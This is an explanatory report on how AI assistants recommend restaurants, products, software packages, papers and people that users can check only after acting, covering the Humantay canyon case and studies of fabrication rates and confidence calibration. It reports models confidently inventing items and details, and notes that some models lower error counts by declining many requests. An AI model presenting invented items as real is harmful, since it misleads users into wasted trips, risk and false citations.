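# How AI assistants should recommend things that users can check only after acting

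## Recommendations that can be checked only by acting on them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs that answer requests written in everyday language. People often ask them what to buy, where to eat, whom to consult or what to read. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults who used an AI system at least once a month. In the previous 30 days, 49.9% had used a chatbot for "research or recommendations", more than for any other purpose.

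Users discover bad recommendations later than most other bad answers. They can often catch an arithmetic error by rereading the answer. But a recommendation for a restaurant that does not exist reads like one for a real restaurant, so they may not discover the error until they get to the address.

An assistant's wording comes from a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. The model builds an answer piece by piece, adding a likely continuation each time. Many assistants can also search the web before they answer, but the model still writes the sentences. Rayid Ghani, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told the BBC that such a model "just knows words", a remark repeated in ZME Science's *Why trusting AI to plan your vacation could be a total disaster*. That undersells current models, but it identifies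 the weakness that matters for recommendations, which is that a model can describe an invented trail as smoothly as a real one.

A fabrication is an item, or a fact about an item, that the model made up and presented as real. Journalists and researchers usually call this a hallucination. The danger is greatest with long-tail items, which are real products, venues, people or papers that the model's training text seldom mentions. Bassett (2023) warned in the National Geographic article *AI can help you plan your next trip* that assistants invent travel facts, especially about small or remote places. People most need help with these places because they already know about famous ones like the Eiffel Tower.

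### The Sacred Canyon of Humantay

The BBC reported the best-known case, from Peru, in September 2025. Miguel Ángel Góngora Meza, who founded and runs the trekking company Evolution Treks Peru, was preparing for a hike in the Andes when he overheard two tourists talking. They were on their way to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay" without a guide. They showed him a screenshot of the description, which he remembered as "confidently written and full of vivid adjectives". The canyon does not exist, and he explained that its name combined two places unrelated to the description.

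ZME Science reported that the pair had already spent nearly $160 to get to a rural road with no guide and no destination. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1636* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, attributes the payment to one of the two and places the road near Mollepata. The larger risk was physical. Góngora Meza, who stepped in before the pair came to harm, warned in Futurism's *AI Endangering Tourists by Sending Them to Nonexistent Landmarks in Hazardous Locations* that walkers who follow such a fantasy can end up at 4,000 metres, short of oxygen and without a phone signal.

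The story rests on the account of one guide, who has a business interest in guided walks. A travel blogger, fialka, in *AI didn't ruin your trip, you did*, found it a little too convenient and wrote to the BBC's journalist, who confirmed that it was based on the guide's own experience and expertise, with no further proof. The four reports listed in the incident database don't corroborate it. They are the BBC's article, a Brazilian version of it, a Spanish article on invented destinations, and a page from the guide's own company. The database's editors accordingly write "reportedly" and "purportedly", and give the exact date as unknown. The case can illustrate how this kind of failure unfolds, but estimating how often assistants invent places takes systematic measurement.

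It is easy to believe that an AI assistant invented the canyon, and even fialka did not doubt that one could have. A year later, *What is behind the rise in fake tourist attractions* (Corry, 2026) listed hot springs in Tasmania that exist only in AI output. DW's *Can AI really plan the perfect trip?* (2026) still gave hallucinations and old data as the reasons to doubt AI travel planners.

### Search, experience and credence goods

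Economists classify goods by whether and when buyers can judge their quality. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities from experience qualities. As he restated the distinction in *Advertising as Information* (1974), a buyer can determine a brand's search qualities, such as the style of a dress, by inspection before paying, but learns its experience qualities, such as the taste of canned tuna, only afterwards. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, which the buyer cannot evaluate in normal use even after buying them. Car repair is the standard example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) explain in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the seller of a credence good knows better than the customer what the customer needs. If the car runs again, the customer can see that the problem has gone but cannot tell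 whether a cheaper repair would have fixed it.

Few goods fit neatly into one class. A car's buyer learns about its colour, ride and long-term reliability at different times. *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980) proposed applying the terms to a good's attributes rather than to the good itself.

On that reading, an assistant's recommendation combines search, experience and credence attributes. Whether a restaurant is quiet enough for a conversation with an elderly parent is an experience attribute. Whether a surgeon's advice to operate was sound may always remain a credence attribute. Whether the restaurant or the surgeon exists is a search attribute, since anyone can look it up before setting out. Nelson's scheme has no separate place for existence because a shopper picking up a tin of tuna in 1970 could take the brand's existence for granted. An assistant can recommend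 something that may not exist without giving any sign of this, and the user then treats existence as an experience attribute, to be discovered on the spot.

Nelson's account of advertising also explains why people could safely be trusting. A seller who lies about a search quality gains little, because customers notice before they buy, and the seller loses credibility and still has to deal with visitors who buy nothing. Nelson allowed two exceptions. An advertisement cannot convey some search qualities, such as the "charm" of an apartment, so it may pay the advertiser to exaggerate a quality that it can convey. Customers also pay for their journey before they can spot the lie, so an advertiser may profit from exaggerating up to roughly the cost of that journey. The $160 in Peru fits this second exception, except that there was no advertiser. An invented canyon has no owner whose reputation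 could suffer and no staff who have to deal with annoyed visitors. The assistant's developer may lose some goodwill if the tourists complain, but nobody at the supposed destination has a reason to correct the description.

In *Has the web transformed experience goods into search goods?*, Nakayama, Sutcliffe and Wan (2010) compared earlier surveys in which people had rated goods on this scale, added a small survey of their own, and found no significant shift toward goods that buyers can judge before purchase. The study long predates today's assistants, and the surveys used different methods and products, so it cannot settle whether the web has had this effect. Their explanation, that more information online does not help buyers who don't know where to look or what to discount, still holds.

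Disclosing facts that users can check can help them more than simply disclosing more. *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026) notes that labelling can turn a credence attribute, which buyers can't verify even after use, into a search attribute, which they can check before buying. An assistant that shows a surgeon's entry in the medical register next to the surgeon's name lets users check the surgeon's licence before acting, but not the surgeon's judgement.

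### What users cannot check and what they do not check

A diner has to eat a meal to know how it tastes. Many diners also arrive without knowing whether the kitchen is open, though they could have called to find out. These problems need different remedies, because better evidence helps only with facts that someone can establish beforehand.

People have long tended to buy things without checking much first. In a working paper on consumer information, the FTC, the US consumer regulator, found that most studies reported little outside research before purchases, except for the most expensive durable goods. Shoppers typically visited a few stores and seldom consulted independent sources. This was partly sensible because they already knew a good deal from experience, but a tourist in an unfamiliar mountain range doesn't have that knowledge.

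Users of assistants report more care than this. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0% of respondents said they always verify factual content and only 8.5% said they rarely verify anything. Warren and colleagues found that 94.7% of their respondents checked some of the time, but only 1.4% always checked and 3.9% never did. These are self-reports, and people like to claim that they check. Stakes also matter, since 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot lacked confidence about health, against 59% for everyday needs. The survey included trip planning in everyday needs, so that category would cover a walk at 4,000 metres.

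How long an item takes to check, and what can go wrong if the user doesn't check it, depend on the kind of item. The times below are rough estimates for someone with a phone.

| Item | Checking first | Finding out later | What exposes an invented one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | A minute on the maker's or a shop's page | Money, a return, a part that does not fit | The attempt to buy it |
| Venue | A minute on a map, or a phone call | The journey and the evening, sometimes safety | Arrival |
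| Specialist | A few minutes in a professional register, then a call | Lost weeks, fees, an untreated problem | The attempt to book |
| Paper | A minute in a catalogue, an hour to read it | A false citation under the user's own name | Nothing, until a reader looks for it |

Recommending an invented product usually does little harm, because the user can't buy it. Wrong specifications for a real product are more harmful. But a writer can cite a paper without ever obtaining it, so an invented reference can go unnoticed through drafting, submission and publication.

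In every row, the check seems to cost much less than the loss. Suppose a check takes a dollar's worth of time and a wasted journey costs $160. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the assistant invented the place exceeds 1 in 160, or about 0.6%. A traveller who skips the check either thinks the chance is lower than that or hasn't considered it.

A check can also be inconclusive. A map listing with recent reviews makes it nearly certain that a restaurant exists, but an empty search result is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a real village restaurant may have no website and few reviews. Obscure items are therefore harder to check, and they are also more likely to be fabricated.

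### Five claims in one recommendation

Suppose a visitor to a coastal town asks an AI assistant for a quiet restaurant for Monday evening, with food safe for a guest with coeliac disease. The assistant suggests the Old Mill, a family-run place by the harbour that is open every evening and has a gluten-free menu. That suggestion contains at least five claims.

The existence claim, which usually goes unstated, is that the town has a restaurant called the Old Mill. A single independent record can establish it, such as a map entry, a business register entry or a photograph of the front door. If the claim is false, the visitor finds out when trying to book or, failing that, on the harbour front. The Humantay canyon recommendation failed on this claim, and if a place doesn't exist, the other claims about it can't be true either.

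The Old Mill may have been a real place that closed last winter. Only evidence with a date can support the claim that it is still open. A favorable review from 2022 shows that it existed then, but provides almost no evidence that it will be open next Monday. ZME Science reports that an assistant sent a family to Laurel Falls in the Smoky Mountains, and the mother later learned from Facebook that the trail had been closed for 18 months.

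There may also be two Old Mills, one by the harbour and another 40 kilometres inland. The identity claim is that the description belongs to the place the name refers to. Testing it means matching the name to an address and the address to the description, since either match can be right when the other is wrong. When the same traveller asked about swimming in San Sebastián, an assistant confused the city's aquarium with its beach and warned her about sharks. A careless check can miss this kind of confusion, because a search for the name does return a real place.

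The detail claim covers opening hours, prices and the gluten-free menu. Each detail needs its own source and goes out of date at its own pace. Great Walks' *The perils of letting AI plan your next trip* (2025) describes how Dana Yao and her husband climbed Mount Misen in Japan for the sunset. ChatGPT had told them the last ropeway down was at half past five, but it had already closed when they reached the station. The mountain and the ropeway were real, and the couple discovered the error only when they needed the ride down. The guest with coeliac disease might discover a wrong detail only hours after dinner.

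Finally, the fit claim is that the Old Mill suits this visitor. The visitor can check part of this at once against the request. ZME Science mentions an Alaska itinerary that left out a helicopter ride the traveller had called non-negotiable, which anyone could see by comparing the plan with the prompt. The rest is a matter of taste. The visitor learns some of it over the evening but not all, because they do not find out about the better restaurant one street away.

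Research on product advice supports separating claims about a product's identity, its details and its fit with the user's needs. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) argues that a fact the user supplied, an assumption the model added and the final choice of product each need different evidence. If a parent would accept an SUV or a minivan and the model considers only SUVs without saying so, the recommended car may be real, on sale and correctly described, but the advice has still gone wrong. The paper also tests one narrow part of fit by comparing 3,129 car recommendations from seven models with government records and manufacturers' specifications. All the recommendations answered requests that specified a drivetrain or transmission. Only 390, about one in eight, could be checked against the requirement, of which 356 met it and 34 did not. For most of the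 others, the answer did not specify the vehicle, its configuration or the market precisely enough, or the evidence was missing. A claim about fit often cannot be tested until the claims about identity and details are precise.

The recommendation succeeds only if all five claims are true, so its chance of success is the product of their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier claims are true. For a well-known restaurant, invented but plausible figures are 0.98 for existence, 0.95 for currency, 0.99 for identity, 0.90 for details and 0.80 for fit, which multiply to about 0.66. Making existence certain raises this only to 0.68. For an obscure restaurant with a 0.60 probability of existing, and with the other figures unchanged, the total falls to 0.41, and confirming existence would raise the total more than any other check. The severity of each failure also matters,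 since a missing restaurant wastes the whole trip while a noisy dining room spoils only part of an evening.

### Whose job is it to check?

Fialka holds the traveller responsible. She regards the stranded hikers and the couple on Mount Misen as examples of human error, and points out that the ropeway's closing time was posted on its official website and at the station. Her investigation of the canyon story, including the message to the journalist, took about 15 minutes. She argues that people about to walk into the high Andes have no excuse for not checking if a blogger can do it out of curiosity.

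She is right that the checks were cheap, and travellers know better than any assistant what a mistake would cost them. But her argument depends on something prompting the user to check. Older sources of advice often did this by accident. A web search for an invented canyon returns nothing that matches, and a hotel clerk who has never heard of the place looks puzzled. A language model instead gives a complete answer, with a name, a setting and adjectives, and people ordinarily take such detail as a sign that the speaker has been there. In the earlier calculation's terms, the detail lowers the traveller's estimate of the risk below 0.6%, so the check no longer seems worth a dollar.

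*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gives this reply some support. It reports an experiment that gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on display. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants had a web search button beside the chatbot and earned a small bonus for accuracy, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Of the participants, 82 consulted sources other than AI on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked, but people with more prior trust in chatbots checked less.

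The experiment does not isolate fluency as the cause. Yazan and colleagues deliberately gave right and wrong answers a similar structure, so participants had little except the content to go on, and the questions were hard ones about topics such as forest cover and plant diversity. Opening ordinary web pages did not make people more accurate either, perhaps because the researchers had picked questions on which web sources mislead. A restaurant's existence is easier to confirm. Still, the people who checked were mostly those who always check, and participants did not check wrong answers more than right ones.

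An itinerary with ten stops contains about fifty claims of the five kinds, most of them true. Checking them all would work in principle, but a user with time for three checks needs to know which three. The tourists in Peru found out what to check only because a guide happened to overhear them and knew the area well enough to be surprised.

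## How often recommended items turn out not to exist

How often recommended items are missing depends heavily on the kind of item, so a traveller with time for three checks should check the items most likely to be missing. When a researcher asked models for films, only one or two suggestions in a hundred were missing from a large film database. For toys, about half were missing from a large catalogue. The rates for restaurants and software packages fall between those two, and some models have done worse with academic papers than with toys.

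Almost all of these tests used models without web search, so the rates show how often a name is wrong when no one has looked it up. An assistant that searches first may do better.

### Films, local businesses and toys

The most direct comparison between kinds of item is *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026). In May 2026, Ravikumar gave four models from different companies the last 30 items that a real user had rated or reviewed, asked for ten more that the user might like, and looked for each suggestion in the catalogue that the user's history came from. The MovieLens film catalogue had 62,423 titles, and the Amazon toy catalogue had 890,874 products, most of them obscure. The Yelp catalogue had 150,346 local businesses, identified by name and city. Each model made about 3,000 suggestions per catalogue. The table gives the percentage of suggestions that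 matched no entry.

| Model | Films (MovieLens) | Local businesses (Yelp) | Toys (Amazon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 2.0 | 11.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6 | 12.9 | 53.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.7 | 38.7 | 61.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2 | 14.4 | 50.6 |

Apart from GPT-OSS on Yelp, the choice of model mattered far less than the choice of catalogue. If each suggestion failed independently, at about 1% for films and 11% for businesses, a list of ten would include at least one nonexistent item about one time in ten for films and about two times in three for businesses. A list of ten toys would almost always include at least one.

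Popularity also mattered within a catalogue. Ravikumar set aside one item from each user's history and split the users by how popular that item was. Among users whose set-aside toy was one of the more popular ones, 52.1% of Mistral Large's suggestions were in the catalogue, compared with 28.2% among the rest. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share fell from 50.0% to 40.0%, and the fall was smaller on Yelp. The size of the drop is uncertain, because these percentages fit the overall rates only if the group with less popular items had about 18 of the 300 users. Still, a drop would be expected if models do worst with long-tail items.

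### Deciding whether a title is in the catalogue

Models rarely copy a catalogue's wording. A model may write *Se7en* where MovieLens has "Seven (a.k.a. Se7en) (1995)", and a toy's listing can be a dozen words long, which no model reproduces in full. Researchers therefore use a string matcher, a program that checks whether two titles are close enough to count as the same item. Even after Ravikumar normalized accents and similar details, exact matching recovered only 49.6% of the items that a human annotator had found in the catalogues.

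The most common looser rule, token-set matching, gives a perfect score whenever all the words of one title appear in the other. A catalogue entry titled "Train Set" would match "Brightwood Alpine Train Set with Tunnel", even if no one has made such a toy. In a catalogue of 890,874 toys, a plausible invented title will often contain all the words of some short entry. A stricter rule, token-sort matching, takes length into account, but it rejects many real items that the catalogue lists under a longer or different name.

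Ravikumar checked the rules against hand labels for 201 suggestions, 78 of them toys. The annotator found no match for 41 of the toys among the candidate entries shown. Judging by their errors on the same candidates, the token-set rule would count only 19 toys as missing and the token-sort rule would count 70. When the token-set rule searched the whole catalogue, which is how researchers normally run it, it left only about 6% of the toys unmatched. Two studies of the same answers could therefore report rates of 6% and 90%.

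The published rates use a fifth method, in which a language model reads eight candidate entries and picks the one, if any, that matches the suggested item. It misjudged about 17 of 78 toys, but its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly cancelled out, so its total was off by only one. The overall rate for toys is therefore more reliable than the verdict on any one toy. Corrected against the human labels, that rate is 51.1%, with a range of 41.5% to 60.7%. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had also written a quarter of the suggestions. Ravikumar found no sign that it favoured its own, but the sample was too small to rule that out.

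### Missing from the catalogue or not real

A suggestion can be missing from a catalogue and still exist. The Amazon data date from 2023, so a toy launched in 2024 counts as missing, as does a toy sold only by other shops. The Yelp data are concentrated in certain regions, so a real café outside them also counts as missing. Ravikumar did not look for the missing items elsewhere. Matching errors aside, the reported rates are therefore upper limits on the share of invented items, and for toys the true share could be much lower than half.

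One of the audit's side experiments suggests that the upper bound can be well above the true figure. When Ravikumar reworded the Yelp request to refer to the catalogue, the share of missing businesses fell from 12.9% to 1.5% for Llama and from 14.4% to 8.9% for Claude. The models may have switched to better-known businesses, or to ones in places that the catalogue covers. The results don't show which, but either way much of the original rate depended on the request's wording.

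The catalogue rate is the right measure for a shop's own assistant, since the shop can't sell what it doesn't list. But a visitor to a coastal town needs to know whether a restaurant exists, even if the catalogue leaves it out. The catalogue may also still list a restaurant that closed last winter, and the audit would wrongly count it as a place the visitor can go.

Developers who have a catalogue can avoid the matching problem by having the model choose item numbers instead of writing names. *SRBench* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models this way on films, beauty products and Yelp businesses, each under two settings. In 44 of the 48 combinations, fewer than 4% of the chosen numbers belonged to no item; the highest rate was 17.5%. A program can discard an invalid number before the user sees it, so the user is not sent to an invented restaurant. But a valid number can still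 be a poor recommendation. Llama 2, an older model, almost never chose an invalid film number, but its five picks included the film the user watched next for only 0.37% of users. Five random picks from the same 1,682 films would include it for about 0.3%.

*Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether models know if a place exists. The researchers used map data to write 2,100 multiple-choice questions per city. A typical question was whether the real Haidian Library or an invented Silver Spoon Cafe is in Beijing, with "none of the other options" as another choice. On the questions about places, GPT-4o-mini scored 44.7% for Beijing, 47.7% for London and 58.0% for New York, while random guessing scored 41% to 43%. Most of the models tested also did better on New York than on the other two cities, and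 they did even worse in regions that people write about less.

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The test also measured recognition, and a model that picks the Silver Spoon Cafe from a list of three options might never have suggested it unprompted. In the test, models more often overlooked real places than accepted invented ones.

### Confidence that hardly moves

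Users could cope with a high failure rate if assistants sounded less sure of toys than of films. Ravikumar had each model rate its confidence in every suggestion from 0 to 100. Average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 across all twelve combinations of model and catalogue, while the share of suggestions found in the catalogue ranged from 39.0% to 99.4%. Well-calibrated models, whose stated confidence matches how often they are right, would have given toys much lower ratings.

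Each model's confidence ratings stayed close to its own average, which was about 85 for Mistral Large and about 73 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. As a result, all four models' ratings were too low for films, at roughly 78 to 86 for titles that were almost always in the catalogue, and too high for toys, by 24 to 43 points. Confidence also stayed about the same for users with less popular tastes, even though the models did worse for them.

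Leaving out the least confident suggestions made almost no difference. Ravikumar tried four cut-offs for each combination, for a total of 48 trials. The largest improvement was a drop of 1.65 percentage points in the share of missing items, and in 18 trials the remaining suggestions were slightly worse than the full list.

Ravikumar's explanation is that the models seem to have rated how well an item suited the user when asked how confident they were in recommending it, while the audit scored whether the item existed. The rewording experiment gives this some support. The request that referred to the catalogue led both models to name more businesses that the catalogue contained, but it raised Llama's average confidence on Yelp from 75 to 86 and lowered Claude's from 67 to 53. Since confidence moved in opposite directions for the same improvement, it can't be measuring existence. The audit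 tested only one alternative wording, on one catalogue, so it doesn't settle whether a better question would produce a useful number.

### Software packages

Programmers build software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download by name from a public registry. Coding assistants often recommend packages, usually by including an instruction to install one. Packages are better than toys for measuring fabrication because programmers download them from the same registry that lists them. If a name isn't in the registry, the install command fails, unless an attacker has registered the name in the meantime.

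In a 2024 study, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Churilov gave the same programming questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The rates ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The only open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, so at least one leading open model now does about as well as commercial models.

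The best models had not improved. The lowest rate in the 2024 study was 3.59%, for GPT-4 Turbo, practically the same as the lowest rate two years later. The comparison may even favor the newer models, because only their rates were corrected for names wrongly counted as invented. Churilov's earlier versions, which checked names against the fixed lists from the 2024 study, had reported 4.6% to 6.1%. Many of the supposed inventions were correct code, because some packages have one name in the registry and another inside a program. Programmers install opencv-python, for instance, but write "import cv2". Checking both registries live in November 2026 and removing such names lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The questions had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

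Models rank differently depending on whether invented packages are counted per package mentioned or per question asked. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned but the lowest per question, with an invented package in 2.2% of its responses, because it declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the questions. Users can use the per-package rate to judge how far to trust a package name they have been given, and the per-question rate to estimate how often they will be given a false one, though a model can lower the per-question rate by not answering.

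The rate of invented packages also depended on how the question was worded. It was 2% to 3% of mentions for questions that programmers had posted online, and about 5% for questions that a language model had written for the study. All five models had 104 invented names in common, and 54 of those are one character away from a real package. Asking a second assistant is therefore a weak check, since it may repeat the mistake.

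### References that models supply on request

An academic reference is a recommendation to read something. Researchers have tested references more than any other kind of item, probably because large databases make them easy to look up. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models released between March 2023 and May 2026 to supply it without web search. The team searched four databases for every title the models gave and checked every close match by hand.

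Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that none of the databases contained. Another 12.0% gave a real title but no working identifier, the number that leads to the paper's official record. In 30.9% both the title and the identifier were right, and in the remaining 1.7% the model declined. The 55.4% is an average across small models and the strongest ones, and the rates for individual models ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. For the five models released in 2026 the rate was 35.3%, which is a better guide to what users might meet now. Even that could overstate everyday rates, because the models were prompted for a complete reference and 50 of the 69 gaps had originally held a fabricated one, so real sources for those claims may be hard to find.

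Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all requests, but it declined to answer 52.1% of them. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never declined and fabricated 13.0% of the time, so a reference from Sonnet was more likely to be real than one from Opus.

Many references to real papers had wrong details. In the terms of the restaurant example, the existence claim was true and a detail claim was false. Among references with a correct title and identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the list of authors only 51.7%. Typically the model gave the correct first author and made up the others. No model got every detail right in more than 54.6% of its responses. Topaz and colleagues did not assess the fit claim, which matters most to a reader and here means that a real paper supports the passage it was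 meant for.

Two other tests found similarly wide ranges. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and could not trace 14.2% to 94.9% of them, depending on the model. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) used a program to check 69,557 references from ten models in four fields. The share marked as fabricated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are probably a little too high, because a follow-up check of 75 references marked as fabricated found that eight were real.

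Naser also varied the request, and all ten models fabricated more references when asked for "recent and influential" ones than for "seminal and foundational" ones. The combined rates given for the two requests, 74.1% and 55.0%, are hard to reconcile with a range whose maximum is 56.8%, so only the direction of the effect is reliable. It fits earlier work that Naser describes, in which fabrication was also more common on less familiar subjects. Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Mugaanyi and colleagues found rates above 80% for prompts that referred to lower-income countries.

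### References that reach published papers

Far larger studies, which newspapers tend to quote, have counted fabricated references in published papers. These counts reveal very little about how often assistants suggest fabricated references, because authors find most references without an assistant and remove some bad suggestions before they submit, and reviewers occasionally catch others.

The largest study is a letter published in *The Lancet* in May 2026 by the group that ran the 26-model test. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, the group checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and identified 4,046 fabrications, or about one in 24,000. The fabrications appeared in 2,810 papers, and publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of those papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in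 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

In their letter, the researchers could not establish what caused the rise. Careless use of AI is one possible cause, but Practical Neurology notes that they also named deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research. It adds that they estimated how many of the flagged references were truly fabricated, but not how many fabrications they had missed. The number missed could be large. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) discusses the letter alongside a study by Zhao and colleagues, who compared the share of untraceable titles before and after language models came into wide use. For 2025, they estimated the rate of hallucinated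 references at 0.27% in PubMed Central, the archive the letter covers, and 1.91% in SSRN, an archive used mainly by social scientists and lawyers. The letter's rate is far lower, partly because the researchers checked only references that had an identifier.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology, including ACL, in 2024 and 2025. A program flagged 2,950 papers that cited something it could not find, and the researchers checked all of them by hand. They found invented references in 295, of which 20 were from 2024 (0.28% of that year's papers) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). They regard these figures as a minimum, because the program considered only references that seemed to point to ACL conferences or to arXiv, a large archive of preprints. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues,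 2027), which also checked suspicious references by hand, confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 papers from a computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 papers.

Some untraceable references have nothing to do with AI. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in an average of 0.89% of published papers on AI and security from 2020 to 2024, a period that began well before ChatGPT. The figure rose to 1.61% in 2025, so the increase is better evidence of assistants' effect than the total is.

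Counts of nonexistent references can be badly wrong. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. In November, İlter withdrew the figure in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) after a reader's question. The program used to check the references had read them from PDF files, where spaces between words sometimes disappear. It had joined identifiers to the text that followed them, looked up the result, and recorded a fabrication when the lookup failed. It had also treated fragments of tables as references and extracted nothing from 16 of the papers.

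This time İlter read the references from the papers' source files and found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%. Eleven of them were in two papers. None of the 13 was among the 939 references that the first audit had called phantoms, so the original program had flagged only real works and debris. Nine of the 13 combined parts of real publications. One gave the correct arXiv number of a well-known paper, Self-Refine, with invented authors and a longer title, so a reader who looked up the number would have found a real paper and probably been satisfied.

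When fabrications are this rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. At a fabrication rate of 0.14%, 14 of every 10,000 references are fabricated, and a checker that wrongly flagged 1% of the real ones would add about 100 false alarms. Current tools do much worse. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on a set that included 71 real references, and the tools wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of these. Published rates based only on automatic flags therefore deserve little trust. False alarms distort tests of what models suggest less, because many more of those references are false.

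### People

There is little evidence about recommended people, and most of it concerns scholars. Existing audits mainly measure which people models favour, and only secondarily whether those people exist. For example, *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Barolo and colleagues in which models asked for top physicists favoured senior, highly cited ones. Such people are famous within their field, so a model is unlikely to need to invent them.

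*Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) examined disparities by gender, race and country. Its prompt asked for exactly 50 scholars in a field, each with a famous paper, and specified that "all of them must be real". Asking for that many names pushes a model beyond those that appeared often in its training data, and a user's request for a long list of specialists does the same. *Who Gets Named* (2026) examined when assistants with web search name individuals at all.

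The clearest example of invented items comes from *Remembering Unequally* (2025), in which researchers asked models for the co-authors of particular scholars. Some responses only told the user to consult a database such as Google Scholar. Another listed five full names as an example based on a "hypothetical search", then advised the user to verify them. A hurried reader could easily mistake those names for the answer.

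None of this gives a rate comparable to those for toys or references, and it offers little help to someone who needs a surgeon or a lawyer. If recommendations of people follow the same pattern as those of other items, an assistant should mostly name real people when asked for a country's leading heart surgeons, but invent names much more often when asked for a hand surgeon in a small town. This is an extrapolation from restaurants and papers, and testing it would require looking up each name in a professional register.

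### Familiar names and exact names

The rates below come from models working without search. Each study defined failure differently, so small differences between rows aren't meaningful.

| Item | What counted as a failure | Range across models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | No match in MovieLens | 0.6–2.7% | Ravikumar |
| Software packages | Not in the registry when the model named it | 3.6–5.0% of mentions | Churilov |
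| Local businesses | No match in Yelp's data | 11.6–38.7% | Ravikumar |
| Toys | No match in Amazon's 2023 data | 49.3–61.0% | Ravikumar |
| Papers, four fields | No close match in three databases | 11.4–56.8% | Naser |
| Papers, biomedicine | Title in none of four databases | 10.2–98.4% | Topaz and colleagues |

Familiarity explains much of the order. Many web pages mention the same films, whereas few pages outside shops mention a particular toy. Comparisons within one kind of item are stronger evidence because they hold more of the other conditions constant. Models did worse with body dysmorphic disorder than with depression, with recent papers than with classic ones, and with Beijing than with New York. We would have to look at training to explain why models invent things when names are unfamiliar instead of saying less.

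The length of the name probably matters too. A film title is usually a few words, while a reference title may be a dozen or more and must be nearly right throughout, and a toy may need a brand, a model and a size. More words give more chances for an error, and a strict matcher counts a garbled version of a real item as missing. Package names are short, and the two registries together hold about five million packages, so a model that guesses a plausible name will sometimes match a real one by luck. That match counts as a success in the table even if the package does something entirely different from what the programmer wanted.

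An assistant that does well with one kind of item may do badly with another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of nonexistent packages among the five models in Churilov's test, but the highest rate of nonexistent references among the ten in Naser's. A single "hallucination rate" for an assistant is therefore little help in judging whether a particular restaurant exists.

Checking restaurants is worthwhile even on a cautious reading of these rates. The lowest Yelp figure for missing businesses was 11.6%. If nine out of ten of those businesses were real but absent from Yelp's data, the chance of an invented restaurant would still be about 1.2%, nearly twice the 0.6% at which checking became worthwhile for the traveller in Peru.

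## Why language models invent rare items

Developers train the language model behind an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, they produce a base model by training it to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. In post-training, they adjust the base model to answer requests helpfully and avoid confident falsehoods. Pretraining lets the model write a convincing name for something it has never read about, and post-training has only partly taught it not to do so.

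### How a model builds a name

Suppose someone asks for a quiet restaurant by the harbour in a small coastal town. The model has learned from many thousands of restaurant names in its training text which words tend to follow which. After "The", it gives some probability to "Old", "Harbour" and "Anchor", and after "The Old", it gives some to "Mill", "Forge" and "Boathouse". "The Old Boathouse" sounds right because both words are common in the names of waterside restaurants and often come in that order. Thirty common openings and forty common endings would make 1,200 names, of which the town might have two or three.

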